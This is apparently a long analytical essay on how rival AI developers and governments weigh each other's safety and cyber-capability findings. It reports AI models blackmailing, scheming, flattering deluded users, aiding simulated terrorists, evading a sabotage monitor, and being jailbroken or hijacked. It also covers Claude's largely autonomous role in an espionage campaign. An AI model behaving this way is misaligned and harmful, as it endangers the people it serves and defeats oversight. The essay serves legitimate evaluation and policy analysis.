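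The full title of Gnewuch and Ruas's paper also claims "greater insularity" for company-funded work, which their figures hardly support. The share of industry-funded papers' citations that went to other industry-funded papers, their basis for scoring insularity, was 2 percentage points above the average share across all the funding groups. Publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups by more. Gnewuch and Ruas also treated all companies as one group, so a Google-funded paper that cites Meta's research adds to the insularity score, although citing a rival would be a sign of openness.

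Even a perfect count of citations between rivals would reveal little about whether they believe each other's results. A researcher may cite a paper because she accepts its result, but also because she used its software, because reviewers expect to see it, or because she intends to refute it. The citation alone shows only that she acknowledged the work. To find out whether anyone checked the result, one would have to pick out the citing papers that reran the original test. Developers may also adopt a result without citing it.

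Conference papers also leave out much of what developers publish about safety. The share of papers funded by industry fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas suspect companies were turning to their own websites and preprints, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4. Developers usually publish system cards (the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that come with a new model) and incident reports this way too.

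### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Researchers who want to make AI less harmful fall into two camps that cut across companies. Those in "AI safety" mostly study how to keep very capable systems under control, and many of them worry about catastrophes. Those in "AI ethics" mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as biased decisions about people.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe an objection to each camp. Critics of safety research say that speculation about distant disasters draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Critics of ethics research say that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Someone persuaded by either objection could ignore that camp's findings without doubting that they are true.

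Roytburg and Miller measured the split by looking at who writes papers together, partly because they consider citation a noisy sign of how readers received a work. They used a keyword search and then a language model check to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed an author as "safety" or "ethics" if the keywords in all of that person's papers came from that camp's list, and as "mixed" otherwise. Their network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

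Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, but this figure evidently excludes ties to mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the network. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties were to other safety researchers, and that 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were to other ethics researchers. If there were x ties between the camps, these percentages imply 2.77x ties within safety and 2.14x within ethics. That makes about 4.92x ties within camps out of 5.92x in all, which is 83.1 per cent without counting any ties to mixed authors.

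Researchers who use only one camp's vocabulary work mostly with others in that camp. If they had picked partners at random, only about half of their ties would have stayed within a camp. But around half of the people who publish regularly on these subjects have used both camps' vocabulary, though for some that may mean only a stray keyword.

Other measures in the paper show a smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller could link 16.9 per cent of pairs of authors from opposite camps through a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with the 21.5 per cent they would have expected if the camp labels were random. Pairs of ethics researchers were linked even less often, at 15.0 per cent. With chains of up to seven co-authorships, the gap between the camps was no longer statistically significant.

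They also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the camp labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than from who belongs to which camp.

The split fits the idea that a reader's camp may matter more than her employer when she judges a developer's safety finding. But co-authorship doesn't show what researchers believe, and they also work apart because they study different things.

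### American tests of Chinese models

Competition between American and Chinese developers also involves their governments. The US government tests Chinese models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI sells no models, so to an American company it is a third-party evaluator, but a Chinese company has reason to see it as an arm of a rival state. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's September 2025 announcement of its DeepSeek results contains the phrase "adversary AI".

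For that evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them than agents built on leading American models.

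In the same announcement, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese engineer has good reason to discount that statement but much less reason to discount the 94 per cent figure, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone with enough hardware can run a similar test. But a reader put off by Lutnick's statement may never try to check the figure.

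DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro was when CAISI tested it in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

To combine its results, CAISI used an approach from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

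p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the full set of scores. It then put ability on a scale where each 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time, and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

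Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 90 per cent for DeepSeek's model and 91 for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 60. A model can do better on public tests because the questions were in its training data, and a developer can choose to report only the tests on which its model does well. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick tests based on the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score, which suggests that it had set the model up properly.

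These precautions should reassure a sceptical reader in Beijing, but that reader still has to take some things on trust. Because PortBench is private, developers can't train on it, but DeepSeek also can't check the result that is most damaging to it.

Some of CAISI's findings favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An agency with orders to advance American leadership had no obvious reason to invent the 2026 finding, so it has some of the credibility of an admission against interest. However, news that China is catching up can also help an agency argue for money and attention.

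CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most mixed findings of these reports. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released GLM-5.2 that June, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable model with public weights at the time. CAISI rated its overall ability equal to that of an American model from six months earlier, and its hacking ability equal to that of one from four months earlier. In the main hijacking test, none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried diverted the model. GLM-5.2 also refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to build working attacks on a web browser's software when no bad purpose was stated, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

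CAISI tested the models' safeguards under somewhat different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' additional filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service. CAISI warns that testing that service might give different results. This method helps show what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, who could run it without the filters, but it is a poor guide to how carefully Z.ai protects its own service.

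The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In November 2025, CAISI had rated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

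Britain's involvement makes the result harder to dismiss as American salesmanship, but it adds less as a check because UK AISI and CAISI produced one joint evaluation rather than two independent ones. Each attempt stopped at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which could hold back a model that works at great length. Other parts of the set-up can affect scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on a hacking benchmark in this report, while CAISI had scored it at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark earlier that month.

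### What Chinese developers take up from abroad

In September 2025 CAISI criticised DeepSeek's agents for being vulnerable to hijacking, and nine months later another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which resisted hijacking well. Z.ai could have been responding to the warning from abroad. But it may already have been working on the problem, since agent hijacking was well known by then and customers wanted reliable agents.

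There is clearer evidence that Chinese developers use foreign capability tests. DeepSeek and Z.ai both publish scores on GPQA-Diamond, which researchers at New York University wrote, and Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 by comparing it with Anthropic's models. However, CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no benchmark results of its own for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. Companies have a commercial incentive to publish high scores on a famous science test because they win customers, whereas publishing results on dangerous abilities can only cause embarrassment. American companies have the same incentive, so the omission isn't evidence of hostility to foreign safety work.

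Other Chinese organisations have borrowed from that work openly. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Like Western developers' safety frameworks, it relies on thresholds, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. An organisation can borrow this structure without trusting a particular American company's test results.

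## Two cyber warnings from Anthropic: the espionage report of 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies. In April 2026 it announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and suggested that the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release to the public. Outsiders could check much more of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview than of its earlier report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could test Mythos Preview itself, but only Anthropic had full records of what Claude had done for the hackers.

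### What Anthropic reported about GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in the middle of that September. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

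The claim that drew attention was Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic put the human part at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It believed this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

Anthropic did not explain exactly what the 80 to 90 per cent was a percentage of. It mentioned the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but not how it had combined them. It gave working times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share in both examples would be between about 86 and 99 per cent. But the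 few minutes a person spends deciding whether to go ahead may matter more than hours of routine searching.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the software framework that fed Claude its tasks, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Claude also had to wait at several points while a person checked its output. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said it still needed a human operator. The figure could therefore be accurate for the work inside the attacks and still make readers think Claude acted more independently than it did. CyberScoop's article also opens by saying the group breached at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic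 had claimed that many targets and only a handful of breaches.

In the report, Anthropic admits that spies used its product against governments, and that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data. These admissions hurt the company, but other statements in the report help it. Anthropic says that it caught the spies, that Claude worked at a speed no human team could match, and that security teams should now use AI for defence, as its own investigators had done with Claude. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is partly an admission against interest and partly an advertisement.

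The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter post, which had said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The correct description was thousands of requests, often several per second. The original rate was roughly a thousand times too high, and readers without the logs could have suspected the error but not confirmed it.

### What the critics objected to

Critics of the 2025 espionage report complained that it lacked evidence, doubted that Claude could have done what Anthropic described, and suspected Anthropic's motives. Only the last objection depends on who published the report.

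Security researchers complained most that Anthropic's report lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would have let defenders check whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) explains that investigators usually publish such traces, such as the tools the attackers used or the computers they worked from. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who listed what a threat report normally contains and found none of it in Anthropic's. The security blog mbgsec (2025) made the same complaint, but added that Anthropic had disclosed enough of a blueprint for a capable hacker to copy the approach.

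Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted different evidence. She asked to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to intervene.

The indicators Beaumont wanted would not have been enough to verify Anthropic's main claim. A bank that found one of the group's addresses in its own logs could confirm that the attack had happened, but not whether a person or a model had been directing it. To check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, an outsider would need the session records that Easterly asked for, which Anthropic holds and which probably contain victims' data.

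*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Other researchers compared AI to older hacking software, which had saved attackers time without making their attacks more severe. Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if the group failed against most of its targets, and whether people working by hand would have done better, but Anthropic offered no comparison that could answer this.

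Beaumont had almost the opposite doubt. He thought the group had used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. If he is right, Tentler's disbelief is harder to sustain, because running familiar tools is easier for a model than inventing new ones. Klein's account also partly answers Tentler. The group may have got more out of Claude than ordinary users do because it had put a lot of skilled labour into building the framework and checking the results. CyberScoop mentions that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework and a public version of ChatGPT. Their work made Anthropic's claim more plausible, though it couldn't show what Claude had done in September.

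Some people doubted the Chinese connection. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers with their own models would choose an American one whose owner was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He had further evidence that he would not disclose, so readers again had to take part of the case on trust.

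Critics of Anthropic's motives were blunter. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator who had raised the alarm that the senator was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture" (rules that protect established companies). LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

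LeCun was the only one of these critics who worked for a rival developer. Meta, his employer, had released models that anyone could download, so it stood to lose from the regulation he feared. This gives readers about as much reason to discount his remark as he had to discount the report.

However, suspicion of a source can rest on evidence. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and its fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad audience of non-experts. Readers who remember this have a reason to doubt later claims of the same kind from Anthropic, even if they have no feelings about the company.

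The Stack also compared the report with two others from the month before. Volexity, a security firm, had published indicators along with its judgement that a China-linked group was using language models, and had warned that such judgements are hard to make credibly. OpenAI had described fairly basic malware and matched the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue. Both companies made smaller claims than Anthropic and supported them with more detail. The comparison suggests that many of the critics would have been easier on Anthropic if it had published more, but it doesn't show how they would have treated an equally sparse report from a security firm.

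### Anthropic's reply and its later reports

Klein answered the complaint about indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them, but only with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. It did not want to give them to the general public. Some rival developers may therefore have been able to check for the group's traces while critics complained that nobody could. There is no public record of which companies received the indicators or what they found, so the argument in the press is a poor guide to what Anthropic's competitors did with the warning.

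Later support for the report has come mostly from Anthropic itself. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other users among 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, and GTG-1002 scored 100 against an average of 46.8. It used 30 of the techniques in the standard catalogue, against a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk users used a similar number. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because it had Claude link the stages of an attack together.

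The score of 100 does little to confirm Anthropic's account. Anthropic designed the scale, which counts the model's contribution to the harm, and applied it to its own records, so a case it had already judged to be highly autonomous was bound to score high. Verizon, the American telecoms company, included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but those results still came only from Anthropic's records. The study does give Tentler some support, because most of the banned users had Claude help them prepare attacks and few used it to act inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 was therefore exceptional if it did what Anthropic described.

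Malpedia, a library of malware research hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists only Anthropic's publications as related to the GTG-1002 report. No victim or government appears to have published its own account of the intrusions, though Malpedia's list may be incomplete.

Anthropic did become more open about other cases. Its threat report of September 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, supplies indicators for several of the operations it describes, including network addresses, domain names and malware names. It also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, as WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported. These are closer to what Easterly had asked for. Readers can compare part of the report's account of a Russian espionage operation with a report Microsoft published in July on a method the group used. This openness fits the critics' demands, though Anthropic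 may simply have had less to protect in these cases.

GTG-1002 is not among the groups that Malpedia lists for the September report, so the group's indicators seem to have stayed private. Anthropic wrote that the group's way of working had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but this finding also comes from Anthropic's own records.

The September report also describes a case of fraudulent dating apps whose operators used other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies. A developer that receives such a notice can search its own logs, so it doesn't have to decide how far to trust Anthropic.

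In the report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic competes with these developers, and its figures, such as the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, come from its own logs. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, three American security agencies had made a similar accusation earlier that week. Their agreement will probably persuade American readers more than Chinese ones.

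### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only about 40 organisations. Some joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose members exchange information about how they are testing the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", though he conceded that some of the concerns were legitimate. Both points can be true, because a company can use a real danger to advertise its product. Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, which normally makes a warning more credible, but it also presented Mythos Preview as a product so powerful that only selected organisations could have it. Altman had an interest too, because OpenAI sells competing models, and arguing about either company's motives could not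 establish what the model was able to do.

AISI was in a better position to find out whether Mythos Preview was a real step up in hacking ability. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes this as AISI's task, rather than judging why Anthropic had made the claim. AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tasks, which it chose itself.

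AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The harder test was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI and its American counterpart later used on Kimi K3. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

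With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also gave Opus 4.6 ten attempts, none of which succeeded. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is better evidence of progress than the three complete runs, because it uses what happened in every attempt.

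The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had instructed Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence that it cannot attack industrial systems.

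Both believers and sceptics cited these limits. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos Preview was about level with other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the easier isolated challenges, and that its advantage showed in long sequences of actions. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, considered the question still open because AISI had been unable to establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model can't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, which went beyond AISI's findings because AISI had not tested such networks.

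Even so, the argument over Mythos Preview was better than the one over GTG-1002, when people had little evidence for deciding whether to believe Anthropic. This time they could argue about how much a test without defenders proves, a question researchers can answer with more testing.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The Decoder noted that no model had passed the industrial simulation before. But AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished the company-network attack in 2 of 10 attempts in the first results and 3 of 10 in the May post.

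Within about a month of Anthropic's announcement, Altman's company had a model that did roughly as well on this test as the first version of Mythos Preview. This made it hard to argue that Anthropic had invented the danger for publicity. It also made Mythos Preview look less unusual than its restricted release had implied.

### How OpenAI limited its own models

OpenAI then restricted the hacking abilities of its own models more and more tightly. It may have accepted Anthropic's reasoning, or it may have reached the same conclusion through its own tests. If Anthropic persuaded it, the restrictions should begin or clearly change after April 2026, whereas restrictions based on OpenAI's own tests should follow the results for its models, regardless of Anthropic's announcements.

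OpenAI had the beginnings of such a policy well before Mythos Preview. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and already treated cybersecurity as a high-risk area, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's models had improved on capture-the-flag challenges from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. It also reported OpenAI's warning that coming models might reach "High", the level below "Critical" in the framework.

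On 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and described the rating as a precaution. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to an older, less capable model. On the day of the release, OpenAI also began a pilot that gave people doing defensive work easier access if they verified their identity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Security teams that needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

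A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended this arrangement to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The remark didn't name Anthropic, but it reads like an objection to Anthropic choosing 40 organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026) saw the launch as part of a wider move from blanket restrictions to controls based on identity.

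The timing suggests that Anthropic's announcement may have hurried OpenAI, although OpenAI must have begun work on the new version earlier. OpenAI responded by offering its own product to more defenders, as one would expect from a competitor for the same customers. This is nearly the opposite of accepting Anthropic's case for a very small release. In practice, however, the two companies were closer than their language suggested. OpenAI started GPT-5.4-Cyber with a limited group of vetted security companies and researchers, and in May it opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

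OpenAI tightened its controls most in August and September, over a model called Astra. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It cited internal tests from the previous few days, together with expert assessments. Eleven days later, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. One was the early evidence about Astra, and the other was the incident in July in which its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. (Astra was not involved, Fortune (2026) reported.)

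By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the Critical rating. This rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. A small group of testers got the model's most advanced cyber functions first. OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

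The order of events suggests that OpenAI acted on its own measurements. It had a framework, a High rating and identity checks before Mythos Preview became public, and it tightened its rules when its own models improved or its own agents caused harm. OpenAI also cites only its own tests, but this is weaker evidence because companies rarely credit a competitor for changing their minds.

AISI's figures help explain how two rivals could arrive at similar rules separately. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. If every leading developer's models were improving this quickly, each developer would soon have had to decide who could use them for hacking. The companies also faced the same government, and Axios reported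 that by May the White House was discussing executive actions on how new models reach the public.

Anthropic may still have had some influence on OpenAI. In April OpenAI objected to decisions being made centrally about who may defend themselves, yet in September it picked a small group of testers for Astra's most powerful functions. But it released the model itself and restricted only those functions, whereas Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI's internal records from April, which would show whether it changed its plans after the announcement, are not public. On the scale of uptake, Altman acknowledged part of the warning in his concession, but there is no proof that OpenAI also adopted any of it.

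Anthropic meanwhile moved towards OpenAI's arrangement. By June it had a Cyber Verification Program that let defenders keep using its models for sensitive work. By September it was offering the public a model called Fable, which had strengthened cyber safeguards, but not its Mythos models. Both companies now offered a safeguarded model to the public and gave selected users fuller access. Anthropic may have copied this from OpenAI, or customers who needed the tools for defence may have pushed both companies towards it.

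OpenAI's rating of Astra also resembles the kind of claim that Altman had mocked. OpenAI announced, largely based on its own tests, that Astra was dangerously good at hacking. Its definition of Critical covers well-protected systems, and AISI had been unable to assess whether Mythos Preview could hack those. OpenAI also supplied the evidence that its safeguards worked. In its tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

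Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned customers that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including long-running tasks unrelated to security. A company that only wanted to frighten people into buying its model would have little reason to make it less convenient to use. But Anthropic could have made the same defence in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from nearly all its customers.

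## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. In their later warnings about hacking, each company reported on its own models, and the other had to decide how much to believe.

### The models and the tests

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models in June and early July. Two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini reason in writing first. Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested those two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models.

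Both companies tested the models through the API, the interface that outside programmers use, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or the Claude app. Each also relaxed some of its models' filters for the other's tests, because a filter that blocks a harmful request hides how the model would have responded.

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that played users in invented situations. It worked from 250 scenario descriptions and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts. Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it.

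OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed their instructions under pressure and resisted jailbreaks, and whether they made up facts or schemed, for instance by lying about what they had done.

The companies exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues explain that they wanted to avoid major misunderstandings about either company's models.

### Anthropic's findings

Anthropic concluded that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in these tests. The summary of its report includes o4-mini in that conclusion, but the body lists o4-mini, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as worse than Claude on many measures.

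The worst results concerned misuse. The auditor first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 standing instructions that encouraged cooperation. The models then gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to plan terrorist attacks, make drugs or buy nuclear materials, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. In the most serious cases, a model began by questioning a user's apparent delusions and ended by encouraging them. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one bad case, though, o3 sided with a supposed cancer patient who believed an oncologist was poisoning them. Anthropic published average scores but warned that their absolute values are meaningless because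 they depend on which situations the auditor happened to try.

o3 did less well in other tests. It refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. It blackmailed someone in 9 per cent of runs of one scenario, though Anthropic had altered the scenario for o3, so the figure isn't comparable with Claude's. When a different automated auditor investigated each model 50 times without prepared scenarios, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

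Anthropic also reported that, in absolute terms, its own models posed a much greater risk of hidden sabotage than OpenAI's. It attributed most of this gap to Claude being better at using the tools in Anthropic's test set-up.

### OpenAI's findings

The Claude models did best on what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its built-in policies first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's requests. OpenAI hid a password in the developer's instructions and tried to trick each model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations, where users tried to talk the model out of its instructions, both Claude models beat o3.

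OpenAI tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and its main weakness was requests phrased in the past tense. When OpenAI asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both Claude models treated the request as a history question and answered it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered such requests much more consistently.

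The models differed most on hallucination, which is when a model states something false as fact. Without access to the web, Claude refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of factual questions. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as Claude, but also more false ones. The older GPT-4o did best on that test.

OpenAI had designed 13 scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, and ran each 100 times. In one, a model receives an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more often. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* gives average scheming rates below 25 per cent for every model. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies'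 models.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Both companies had good reasons to qualify their results. OpenAI warned that it was "not appropriate to draw sweeping claims from these results", and Anthropic warned that it was "not prioritizing precise quantitative comparisons".

Companies build tests around the faults of their own models, which can make a rival's model look safer by comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 attacks work on each of two models, but mostly different ones. One company collects the 10 that work on its own model and tries them on its rival's, where only one works. In this test the company's model resists none of the attacks and the rival's resists 90 per cent, although the two models are equally robust.

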